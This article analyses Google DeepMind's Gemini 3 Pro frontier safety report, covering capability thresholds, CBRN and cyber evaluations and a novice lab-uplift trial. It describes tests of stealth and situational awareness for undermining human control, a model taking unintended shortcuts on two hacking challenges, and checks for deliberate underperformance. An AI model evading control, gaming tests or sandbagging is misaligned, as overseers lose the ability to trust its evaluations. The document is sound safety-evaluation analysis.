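# The Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report of November 2025

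## What is the report, and how does it reach a verdict?

Gemini 3 Pro is an AI model that Google released on 18 November 2025 in the Gemini app, in its search engine's AI Mode and through its services for software developers. It accepts text, images, audio and video, up to a million tokens (roughly, word fragments) at a time, and answers in text. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes it as the company's most advanced model for complex tasks. By February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) used that description for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

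Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, released the 25-page *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) alongside the model. The report examines only whether Gemini 3 Pro was capable enough to help cause severe harm. It covers five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation of people; machine learning research and development (ML R&D); and misalignment, which here means a model working against the people who are supposed to control it. The laboratory concluded that the model had reached none of the danger levels it had defined, although the model triggered an early warning for cyber attacks. On launch day, the technology news site The Stack directed readers to the report as a corrective to the hype.

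A model card is a short standard document on a model's design, uses, limits and test results. Gemini 3 Pro's card is eight pages long and covers training data, hardware, benchmark scores and everyday content safety. Its last page reprints the summary table from the longer report, which is the only overlap between the two documents. Anyone who reads only the card learns the verdicts, with a line or two of grounds for each, but not the methods. In the card, but not in the longer report, Google DeepMind says that frontier safety tests in Deep Think mode, an optional setting for harder problems, gave results consistent with the original assessment. It gives no figures for these tests.

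This seems to have been Google's first separate report of the kind. For the previous generation, Gemini 2.5, the company put such results inside other documents. Those for Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared in a technical report on the whole model family and in the model's own card. Fortune reported that one governance expert called the card's six-page first version "meager". Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), from August of that year, gives about two thirds of its 20 pages to such results. Google DeepMind's web page about the safety framework, which dates from April 2026 or later, lists Gemini 3 Pro's as the only separate safety report, though the company does not call it the first. Later documents are much longer, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs past 90 pages.

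### The framework and its critical capability levels

The report bases its verdicts on the Frontier Safety Framework (FSF), a set of rules Google DeepMind wrote for its own most capable models. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024 and the second in February 2025. The report follows the third, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which came out on 22 September 2025, eight weeks before Gemini 3 Pro.

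Its central concept is the critical capability level (CCL), the level at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody adds safeguards. To set a CCL, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm, then works out the minimum set of capabilities a model would need to do so in each way.

The cyber level is a typical example. A model reaches this level when it gives enough uplift with high-impact cyber attacks to cause additional expected harm at a severe scale. "Uplift" is the extra ability a person gains from the model. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, as Google DeepMind explains in a footnote. "Expected" presumably has its usual sense, the size of a harm weighted by its likelihood. Version 3.0 does not give a number for "severe".

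A CCL describes a model without added safeguards, so a finding that Gemini 3 Pro is below one amounts to a claim that the model would not add severe expected harm by that route even without those safeguards. If a model did reach a CCL, Google could still release it after meeting a different set of conditions.

Gemini 3 Pro was evaluated against seven CCLs. Three cover what the framework calls misuse, with one each for CBRN weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation. Two cover ML R&D, one for speeding up AI progress and one for automating researchers' work. The other two cover misalignment.

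### From a list of risks to a release

The company first surveys possible risks, identifies those that could be severe, and concentrates on the areas where its research suggests present or future models are most likely to cause severe harm. It chose the four main areas this way, along with misalignment as an exploratory fifth, and it commits to continuing to look for other risk areas.

The next step is threat modelling, which means working out in some detail how a harm would come about and where a model would make the difference. For cyber attacks, Google DeepMind took more than ten of the highest-impact attacks of the past 15 years and divided each into seven phases, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. For every attack, it asked one or two specialists what each phase had cost, and estimated how much of the phase AI could foreseeably automate. This gave the company a rough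 estimate of how much AI might reduce the cost of a serious attack, which it used to interpret its test scores. For ML R&D, the company did not try to quantify the downstream harm, because the scenarios are abstract and have no historical precedent, and it set the CCLs "in a holistic sense" instead. Its CBRN estimates are partly numerical, but it calls them highly uncertain.

Then the company tests the model. Version 3.0 calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first deployed externally. Later versions of the same model need another only if they have meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, which the company checks with general benchmarks of skills such as coding and reasoning. The company also used this screening during the launch of Gemini 3 Pro. It ran the full set of CBRN tests, and the misalignment tests, on a "similar earlier version" of the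 model. It applied the results to the final version because the general benchmarks had shown no material change, and did limited extra CBRN testing as a precaution.

Early warning evaluations measure how close a model is to reaching a CCL. They include multiple-choice questions on biology, hacking exercises and a study with human participants. When a test requires the model to act on its own, the testers give it scaffolding, which is software that lets it plan, run commands and retry. People outside Google will build such systems around the model, so testing it without scaffolding would underestimate what they could do with it.

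Google DeepMind compares the results with an alert threshold, which it sets below the CCL. An alert means that the model, or one soon to follow, might reach the CCL before the next assessment. The gap between the threshold and the CCL therefore has to be wide enough to cover the progress made between assessments. If progress speeds up, version 3.0 lets the company test more often or adjust the threshold. For ML R&D, the company may also base the threshold on how much AI is speeding up its own research, instead of on test scores.

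After an alert, specialists inside the company, with outsiders where needed, judge whether the model has reached the CCL itself. In cyber security, experts review the experimental results. In CBRN, the company describes a "holistic, expert-led decision" that draws on all the tests. Findings from external testers, organisations outside Google that examined the model before release, also fed into the judgement. At this stage the company applies a safety margin because its threat models and tests have limits, so the evidence may be misleading. This margin is separate from the one in the alert threshold, which allows for the passage of time. Google DeepMind concedes in the framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

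The last step is deciding whether to accept the risk. Version 3.0 contains risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which the company treats a model as safe enough to develop further or deploy. If a model is below every CCL, its risk counts as acceptable because the model should lack the capabilities that a severe scenario needs. Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro on this basis. It attributes the approval to "Google's internal decision making processes" and names no committee, though in August it had named its Responsibility and Safety Council as the body that reviewed the safety case for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

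### Four possible outcomes

For any one CCL the procedure can end in four ways, and what Google then has to do differs a good deal between them.

The mildest outcome is a result below the alert threshold, such as Gemini 3 Pro's score on machine learning engineering tasks. Google then doesn't have to do anything more in that area until the next assessment is due. It may still apply safeguards for other reasons. It kept them in place for CBRN, for example, although Gemini 3 Pro had not triggered an alert there.

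A model can also meet the alert threshold while the experts rule out the CCL, as happened with Gemini 3 Pro in cyber security. The model solved 11 of 12 hard single-task hacking challenges, but none of 13 newer challenges that simulate a complete attack. Under version 3.0 of the framework, Google must respond to an alert by assessing how near the model is to the CCL, analysing the risk, and drawing up and applying a response plan. Most plans will centre on safeguards, but if a model is still "quite distant" from the CCL, the plan may consist of extra testing. Google does not need a safety case at this stage, and the criterion for release is the same as for a model that set off no alert. Google did continue its cyber safeguards with Gemini 3 Pro, and describes them as precautionary. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April 2026, also lets the company respond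 by updating the alert threshold when a model is still distant from a CCL.

Sometimes the experts cannot tell whether a model has reached a CCL. Google DeepMind then says that it "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and undertakes to "mitigate accordingly". This happened in the CBRN area with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, an enhanced reasoning model from August 2025. The experts who probed the model estimated that it gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the route to an attack, and the company wrote that it needed further study before it could say whether the model had reached the CCL. Google DeepMind launched the model before settling that question, with measures to block dangerous responses, monitoring of use and the power to disable abusive accounts. The Responsibility and Safety Council had already reviewed a safety case built on those measures. Later analysis found that the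 model had not reached the CCL, but the company has published only that conclusion, in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

Version 3.0 is not entirely clear about what it requires in this situation. The label comes from the Gemini 3 Pro report, and the framework has no separate category for doubtful cases. Its test is whether a model "has met or will meet" a CCL, and it requires a safety case for models *reaching* one. The natural reading is that Google should treat doubt like a positive finding, as it did in August under version 2.0. The phrase "mitigate accordingly" supports this reading. But version 3.0 doesn't state it explicitly, and a company under time pressure could read the framework more narrowly.

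A model can also be found to have reached a CCL. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach one in any area, so the example here is hypothetical. A model that could do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI capabilities, at about the same total cost, would reach the automation level for ML R&D. Google would then have to attend to two kinds of safeguard. Security measures protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove any other protection. Version 3.0 recommends a security level for each CCL, on a scale from RAND, an American research institute: level 2 for the misuse CCLs, level 3 for acceleration of AI research and level 4 for its automation. Deployment measures, such as safety training, monitoring and blocking accounts, are meant to stop people from using the dangerous capability, or the model from misusing it.

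The deployment measures require a safety case, which is an argument, open to assessment by others, that shows how the developer has reduced the severe risks linked to a CCL to an appropriate level. It is based on tests of the safeguards, such as how often the model refuses dangerous requests and how well it withstands attempts to trick it. The "appropriate governance function" inside Google must find the safety case adequate before the company deploys the model externally. For the ML R&D levels, the same review must also come before any large-scale use inside Google, because the danger could arise there without any outside customers. Google can continue developing the model in the meantime. The company also aims to share information with government authorities if a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

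These are real obligations, but they leave Google some discretion. In judging the risk, Google may consider what other companies' models can already do. If an equally capable model with weaker safeguards is on the market, a new release adds less danger, and its safeguards need not be as strong. Google may fall short of the recommended security level if it matches what others apply to similar models, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google DeepMind also introduces the whole list of conditions for a model at a CCL with the words "if, for example", which leaves room for acceptance on grounds the framework does not list. The company dropped "for example" from the corresponding passages in April 2026.

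### The five verdicts

| Area | CCL assessed | Main ground for the verdict | Alert threshold | CCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Uplift level 1 | Accurate answers, but generally too little novelty and detail to help low to medium resourced actors significantly | Not reached | Not reached |
| Cyber attacks | Uplift level 1 | 11 of 12 hard single-task challenges solved; 0 of 13 complete attacks | **Met** | Not reached |
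| Harmful manipulation | Level 1 (exploratory) | More effective than non-AI material, but no significant gain over earlier models | Not reached | Not reached |
| ML R&D | Acceleration level 1, automation level 1 | Better than Gemini 2.5 models on engineering tasks, but total score still substantially too low | Not reached | Not reached |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Instrumental reasoning levels 1 and 2 | 3 of 11 situational awareness and 1 of 4 stealth challenges solved | None stated | Not reached |

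The company's own version of this table has no separate column for alerts. It mentions the cyber alert among the results, and its final column reads "CCL not reached" five times. That is correct, but it doesn't distinguish a model that solved nearly all of the hard single-task hacking challenges from one far below the CCL.

The cyber alert is the only one that carried over to Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the first model to meet the cyber threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think met it too. Deep Think also met the CBRN threshold. Gemini 3 Pro does not, though the company revised its definitions between the two models.

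The misalignment row differs from the others because its result, "not reached", is a research finding on which the decision to release Gemini 3 Pro did not formally depend. The row's two levels concern instrumental reasoning, which is roughly the ability to work out what would serve a goal. They depend on whether a model understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, to undermine human control. Google DeepMind calls these levels exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and attaches no risk acceptance criteria to them, so version 3.0 would have set no condition for release even if the model had reached one. For the lower level, version 3.0 offers only an illustrative safeguard, automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. For the higher level, it notes only that research is under way. The company regards the ML R&D levels as the more mature way of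 managing the same risk. The table also labels harmful manipulation "exploratory", but the acceptance criteria do apply there.

### The missing thresholds

Google DeepMind gives many of the scores in the report but no number for any alert threshold. The report says that the manipulation results "did not near" the threshold, that the ML R&D score was "substantially below" it, and that the cyber result was above it.

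For ML R&D, Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning engineering tasks (it left out two that need internet access), and scored the model against a human-written solution, which counts as 1. In August the company reported an average of 0.96 for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and said that this fell short of the alert threshold. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the Gemini 2.5 models but was still substantially below the threshold. If the scale and the threshold stayed the same, the threshold must be well above 0.96, but readers can't tell whether it is 1.2 or 2. RE-Bench is open source, so an outside laboratory could run the tasks on Gemini 3 Pro and get its own score, but it still couldn't tell how close the model is to an alert.

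It is less clear where the cyber alert threshold lies. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was over it in August, with 4 of the 12 hard challenges solved. In the November report, Google DeepMind describes a rise from 6 of 12 for the Gemini 2.5 models to 11 of 12 for Gemini 3 Pro, and adds, "This takes Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold." Taken literally, this means the new model newly crossed the threshold, but according to an earlier page of the same report, its predecessors already had. Perhaps the wording is loose and the threshold is at 4 or lower. The company may also have raised the threshold under the new framework, or it may never have depended on the hard challenges alone. Google DeepMind could settle the question by publishing the threshold.

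Google DeepMind has some justification for not publishing its alert thresholds. Some may not be numbers. The CBRN alert for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think was based mainly on the judgement of experts who had probed the model and its general capabilities, and in the 2026 framework the company says that alert thresholds may draw on expert assessments as well as test results. Secrecy may also be justified in CBRN, where the company withheld details of its threat models in August for fear of helping somebody build a weapon. Neither reason applies well to ML R&D. The company refers to an aggregate score falling below a threshold there, so a figure evidently exists, and the tasks are public and don't involve information that could help somebody build a weapon.

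The gap matters most for comparisons over time. An alert threshold is supposed to give warning while there is still room to act. To check whether it does, a reader would need to know how much room was left and whether the threshold had changed between models. Version 3.0 allows Google to adjust its thresholds. If Google raised one between two reports without saying so, a more capable model could be reported as "below the alert threshold" even though a weaker one had reached it, and nobody outside the company could distinguish this from a real fall in risk.

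## Could the model help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon?

Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro would mostly save a would-be attacker time, but not enough to reach the danger level, CBRN uplift level 1. A model reaches that level if it gives actors with low to medium resources "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". The reference scenarios are routes to an attack that the company worked out from public literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own specialists' judgement. It doesn't publish them or say how much money or training counts as "medium". State weapons programmes presumably fall outside the definition.

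Under this wording, a model can know a great deal of dangerous science without reaching this level, as long as the people it helps could have found the same material on the web or could not act on its answers. The verdict on Gemini 3 Pro uses both grounds. The model's answers were accurate and occasionally actionable, meaning a person could put them into practice, but they generally lacked novelty or detail.

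### Multiple-choice tests

The multiple-choice tests are the only CBRN evidence the company presents as scores. It used biology and chemistry benchmarks written by other organisations. It shuffled the answer options and asked the model each question repeatedly, because a model's choice can vary between runs or depend on the order of the options.

Gemini 3 Pro made statistically significant gains on LAB-Bench, a set of questions about the practical work of biology research. On Cloning Scenarios, the part about planning experiments to assemble DNA, it improved notably over the previous best model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The company found no statistically significant change on the Virology Capabilities Test, which comes from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and covers troubleshooting complex laboratory protocols.

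Google DeepMind treats low scores on these questions as stronger evidence than high scores. The knowledge tested is necessary for causing harm but not sufficient, so a model that fails is less likely to be of much use to an attacker, while a model that passes may or may not be useful. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, explains why this reasoning is less helpful now that models do well. It reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The flat virology result for Gemini 3 Pro is not very reassuring, because a model that was not measurably better than its predecessors at such questions could still have been very good at them.

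The CBRN section of the Gemini 3 Pro report also doesn't state concretely how high the scores would have to be to change its conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) assessed the reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 against *STREAM*, a list of criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests. None of the three stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. Only the Gemini 2.5 Pro report gave confidence intervals for the virology test, but it was also the only one that left out human scores for comparison.

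### Written answers and simulated attackers

Open-ended questions come closer to what an attacker would want, because the model has to explain something instead of picking an option. Google DeepMind wrote questions for each type of weapon, some with follow-ups, and varied the imagined attacker's resources, equipment and aims. Reviewers looked for indirect signs that an answer would give an attacker extra help. They found that the science was generally accurate in every area, but that the answers added little to what was already on the web and consistently lacked the detail that someone with limited resources would need.

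The company also used red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers. Each stage of a scenario came with a short summary of what the internet alone would provide, and the specialists tried to get more than that from the model. In the biological, chemical and radiological scenarios, the model helped mainly by saving time, because it gathered public information in one place. Its answers lacked correct multi-step procedures or enough detail to act on.

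The model's answers to nuclear questions were generally accurate and actionable, so the finding of minimal uplift depends only on their lack of novelty. This is a narrower argument than in the other three areas. An attacker would also need nuclear material, which no chatbot can supply, but the company doesn't use this point to support its finding.

All of this evidence relies on a comparison with the web, which may understate how much the model helps a beginner. The experts who summarise what the internet offers know which pages to trust, which a beginner often doesn't. If a model picks the right facts out of scattered and contradictory sources, the beginner gains something that the comparison may miss. The tests may also overstate the help, because experts know what to ask and may get more out of a model than a beginner would. The company doesn't try to estimate either effect, and it gives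 no numbers for the open-ended questions or the red-teaming.

Testers from outside Google reached broadly similar conclusions. In their own scenario-based red-teaming for chemical and biological risks, they found that Gemini 3 Pro might save time for technically trained users but was of minimal use, and sometimes a hindrance, to people with less training.

The outside testers rated the model's potential for malign misuse in radiological and nuclear risks as "moderate", on a scale of minimal, moderate, significant and catastrophic. They also found its answers too incomplete, and too hard to act on, to provide significant uplift. Google DeepMind calls the rating consistent with its internal results, which found "minimal uplift" in all four areas. Both results can be true, because misuse potential and uplift over the web are different quantities. But the testers did choose "moderate" over "minimal",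 and without definitions of the levels, it is hard to tell how significant that choice is.

### Does saving time matter?

The report's central argument is that Gemini 3 Pro could save an actor with few resources time but would not make them more capable. The internal and external findings both support this, but they are less independent than they seem, because nearly all of them come from specialists who read a model's answers and judged how useful they would be to someone else.

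Saving time can also increase what someone is able to do. They may finish a project that they would otherwise have abandoned, or make three attempts instead of one. The level is about expected harm, so saved time has to count towards it. Google DeepMind accepts this, but judged that the time saved gave too little uplift to reach the level. It doesn't say how much time the model saved or how much would have been enough. The missing figures matter most for people with some technical training, the group that the outside testers thought might benefit. A small group with one trained member could plausibly count as "low to medium resourced".

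In *Gemini 3*, a review of the model's safety documents in his newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz says he thinks Google is relying on the model's lack of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually acquire by doing a thing or watching it done. He allows that this may be an effective barrier for now, but objects that Google doesn't "have a good plan to notice when that tacit knowledge starts to show up". He argues that the company is assuming the change will be gradual and will appear in its tests. Mowshowitz doesn't believe that Gemini 3 Pro poses a frontier safety problem, so his objection is mainly about the next models.

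There is evidence that AI models can do more than save beginners time, at least on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to several leading large language models (LLMs, the type of AI behind chatbots) with novices who did not. The group with the models did better on 7 of 8 biology benchmarks. It also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them. These results don't show whether such gains carry over to a physical laboratory, which is hard to judge from a model's output.

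### The Panoplia trial

Google DeepMind calls the gap between model tests and real-world risk an open question, especially where tacit knowledge is involved. As partial evidence, it cites a randomised controlled trial by Panoplia Laboratories on whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with laboratory work. It lists the trial among its grounds for the verdict and describes the preliminary results as a useful signal, but does not say what they were. The trial belonged to another organisation and was still unpublished, so Google may not have been free to release the results. Even so, readers could not check an important part of the argument.

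The results came out in February 2026 under Panoplia Laboratories' new name, Active Site. A METR post by someone who worked on the trial confirms the name change. The funders also match. Google DeepMind had named the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, as co-funder and coordinator. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a large laboratory study that it was funding with the non-profit Sentinel Bio, and the published paper lists both as funders.

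*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Between June and August 2025, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They worked alone, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together stood in for the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

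The trial randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with the models' safety filters off. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main outcome, registered before the trial began, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

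| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks completed | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | No significant difference (P = 0.759) |
| Cell-growing task completed | 55.3% | 68.8% | Just short of significance (P = 0.059) |
| Cell-growing task, regular attenders only | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | Significant (P = 0.025) |

AI made no detectable difference on the main outcome, but only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the estimate is very imprecise. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

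The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Hong and colleagues calculate that, because the real rates were much lower, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. It succeeded about six days sooner on the cell-growing task. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. However, the researchers chose that analysis after the trial, and they did not correct the individual task results for multiple comparisons. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology* describes the overall result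 as a positive trend that was not statistically significant, which seems fair.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the study's outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was for 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Virologists were less accurate than the other groups, though the samples were small.

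Learning the result changed their view of the danger only a little. Among the 65 who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does at least $1 trillion in damage fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six people lowered their estimates, thirty left them unchanged and nine raised them.

### How far the trial supports the verdict

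The trial supports part of the company's case. Mid-2025 models did not enable most novices to finish a demanding laboratory project in eight weeks, and the beginners' difficulties fit the outside testers' finding that Gemini 3 Pro was of little use to people with less training. Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that some skills are easier to learn by watching than from a chatbot.

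The trial provides only limited evidence. Gemini 2.5 models accounted for 32.6% of the AI text used, and participants could switch between companies' models, so there is no separate result for Gemini. The trial covered only biology and tested only novices. METR points out that testing whether AI helps teams of experts would require different and much harder studies.

The participants may also have used the models poorly. They had four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, though a photograph can help diagnose a failed experiment. But Hong and colleagues found that heavier users did no better on the cell-growing task, so more use alone would probably not have helped. In other respects, the participants had an easier job than a real attacker would. They had a working laboratory and all their materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project.

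The biggest difficulty is that Gemini 3 Pro is newer than the trial's models and had improved in an area where they performed poorly. In the DNA assembly task, the trial's models frequently produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Cloning Scenarios, the benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro made its notable gain, covers planning that kind of work. A better benchmark score does not prove that a novice would do better in the lab, but it makes the older models' failures weak evidence about Gemini 3 Pro.

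This also affects how strong Mowshowitz's objection is. Like many experts, he expected tacit knowledge to be the barrier. But more than half of the internet-only group managed the cell-growing task, which specialists had expected to be hard because people normally learn it from a mentor. In the DNA assembly task, some of the trouble came from mistakes in analysis that better reasoning could fix. The gap might therefore close without any model gaining tacit knowledge of laboratory work, in which case anyone watching only for that knowledge would miss it.

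Google has the beginnings of a way to notice this. The virology benchmark tests troubleshooting, and Google DeepMind says it is investing in its own laboratory trials. But trials are slow. According to METR, this one cost $1.9 million and took four people's dedicated work for more than a year, during which four new frontier models came out. The post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each release. It adds that this works only if a company can still tighten safeguards after release and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. Google can tighten safeguards on a model it hosts itself. But it has given no timetable for its trials, so Mowshowitz's criticism is still fairly strong.

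Google DeepMind writes that its results "do not show evidence" of uplift sufficient for severe harm, but its own procedure sets a stricter test, which is whether the company can rule that uplift out. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stronger protections as a precaution because it could not clearly rule out the corresponding risk, according to Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. The companies' thresholds differ, so this does not show that either was wrong. Their practices also differed less than this comparison suggests, since Google kept its CBRN safeguards on for Gemini 3 Pro.

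The conclusion is plausible for untrained people working alone, but less certain for people with some training. They may gain more from the time saved, and no trial of this kind has tested them yet.

### Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon

Google DeepMind reached the same verdict on its next model but described the model's abilities more strongly. In February 2026 it reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro, tested in Deep Think mode, was below both the CBRN alert threshold and the CCL. In November 2025 it had called Gemini 3 Pro's information accurate and "occasionally actionable", but it now wrote that the new model could provide "highly accurate and actionable information". Its remaining reason for placing the model below the threshold was that the model still failed to offer novel or sufficiently complete instructions for critical stages.

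Some of this difference may come from Deep Think mode, but one of the two reasons for the earlier verdict had still weakened. The model card contains no CBRN scores, so outsiders can't tell by how much.

Gemini 4 Argon followed in October 2026. Google reportedly said it could not rule out that Argon had reached the biological uplift level. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about twelve pages on CBRN risks, compared with about three in the Gemini 3 Pro report. It has a separate section on whether the model recognised that it was being tested or deliberately underperformed, and it describes tests of how well the safeguards against chemical and biological misuse withstand attacks.

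If Google did reach that conclusion about Argon, then the argument it had used for Gemini 3 Pro was no longer enough on its own eleven months later, at least for biology, and Google had to rely more on its safeguards. It would also mean that Google's assessment had detected the kind of change Mowshowitz feared it would miss.

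## Why did the cyber alert persist while the critical level was judged not reached?

Google DeepMind based its CBRN verdict mostly on experts' opinions of what the model wrote, but in cyber security it could count how many practice systems the model broke into. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 challenges in an older hard set, which put it above the alert threshold, but none of the 13 in a newer and harder set. The company took the second result as confirmation that the model was still below the CCL, cyber uplift level 1. The alert and the verdict therefore come from different tests, and the verdict's reliability depends on how well the newer test reflects the harm that the CCL describes.

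### The cost of an attack

The CCL, which Google DeepMind had reworded two months earlier, concerns additional harm from high-impact cyber attacks. No test can measure this directly, so the company uses the cost of an attack to link test results to harm. If AI makes an attack cheaper, more people can afford to try it, and those who already could can try more often. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) make this argument for the company in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They note that an expert can need months to find a previously unknown software flaw, and that such costs have limited complex attacks to well-resourced groups.

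The ten or more past attacks that Google DeepMind studied include targeted ransomware, data theft, espionage by states, attacks on critical national infrastructure, and worms, which spread by themselves from machine to machine. Each has the same seven phases, which the company took from a standard model by the defence firm Lockheed Martin:

1. reconnaissance, or research on the target
2. weaponisation, or preparing the malicious code
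3. delivery
4. exploitation of a weakness
5. installation
6. command and control, which keeps a line open to the captured machine
7. actions on objectives, such as copying out data

The specialists' cost estimates give each phase's share of the total cost of an attack. Multiplying that share by the fraction of the phase that AI can do, then adding the results for all seven phases, gives the saving on the whole attack. If exploitation makes up 40% of an attack's cost and delivery 5%, automating half of the exploitation saves 20% of the total, while automating all of the delivery saves only 5%. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues look for bottlenecks, the phases that are expensive or need rare skill, and choose tests relevant to them.

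Google DeepMind hasn't published any of these cost estimates, and one or two specialists per attack are few people to base them on. Rodriguez and colleagues proposed ending each assessment with a "cost differential score" for the model, but the company gives none for Gemini 3 Pro. It reports how many challenges the model solved, but not how much cheaper the model would make an attack, or how much cheaper it would have to make one to reach the CCL.

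### Two sets of challenges

The company's "key skills" benchmark consists of capture-the-flag exercises. In each one, the model gets an attacker's goal, a description of the computer environment and some tools, and has to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The exercises test reconnaissance, writing hacking tools, using existing tools, and operational security, which means staying hidden during and after an attack.

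The older version, v1, has 50 challenges, each testing a single bottleneck task, such as writing code to exploit a known vulnerability. It is presumably the set that Rodriguez and colleagues describe, which has the same size and the same number of hard challenges. An outside vendor, Pattern Labs, supplied that set and had kept the challenges private so that no model could have been trained on the solutions. Two of the 50 are trivial, 8 easy, 28 medium and 12 hard. A hard challenge requires several insights and a fair amount of programming, and would be difficult even for an experienced practitioner.

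In March 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues reported that an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, from Google's smaller and cheaper line of models, had solved 11 of the 50 challenges, including one hard one. By November, Google DeepMind was reporting that the Gemini 2.5 models had solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and Gemini 3 Pro had solved 11. The company had retired its other cyber tests because they added little information. With only one hard challenge left unsolved, v1 can still show that a model is past the alert threshold, but no longer how far past.

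Google DeepMind had expected this and worked with the same vendor on a second version, v2. Its 13 challenges simulate complete attacks, in which a model might have to survey a target, exploit a weakness to get in, map the internal network and then exploit another weakness to go further. They also cover all seven attack types that Rodriguez and colleagues selected as representative after analysing more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyber attacks: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, SQL injection (slipping commands into a website's database), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and attacks on previously unknown flaws.

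### The two shortcuts

On two of the eleven hard challenges it solved, Gemini 3 Pro got the flag by an unintended shortcut. Google DeepMind's experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier, and that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way. The company counted both as solved to err on the side of caution.

Mowshowitz thinks Google missed the point. He says the model hacked two of the hacking challenges themselves, which he finds "more rather than less troubling". He also reads Google as confirming that the model would have won with the shortcuts closed. That slightly overstates the evidence, since the experts only judged a win likely and Google doesn't report running the repaired challenges.

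His main point is a good one. Real intruders have no reason to follow a planned route, and much of their skill lies in spotting unplanned ways in. But a shortcut can also be a mistake in the exercise's design that no real network would contain. Google DeepMind doesn't describe either shortcut, so outsiders can't tell whether these were such mistakes. The alert probably doesn't depend on the answer, because without the two shortcut solutions the score would still be 9 of 12. That is one and a half times the 6 of 12 that the company gives for the Gemini 2.5 models, two of which had already met the threshold.

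### One success is enough

A challenge counts as solved if the model captures the flag in at least one attempt, and Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would therefore have about a 53% chance (1 − 0.99^75) of being counted as solving the challenge.

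| Model | Attempts per challenge | Chance of credit if 1% of attempts succeed | Chance of credit if 5% succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Pro | 10 to 30 | 10% to 26% | 40% to 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (hard challenges) | 50 | 39% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75 | 53% | 98% |
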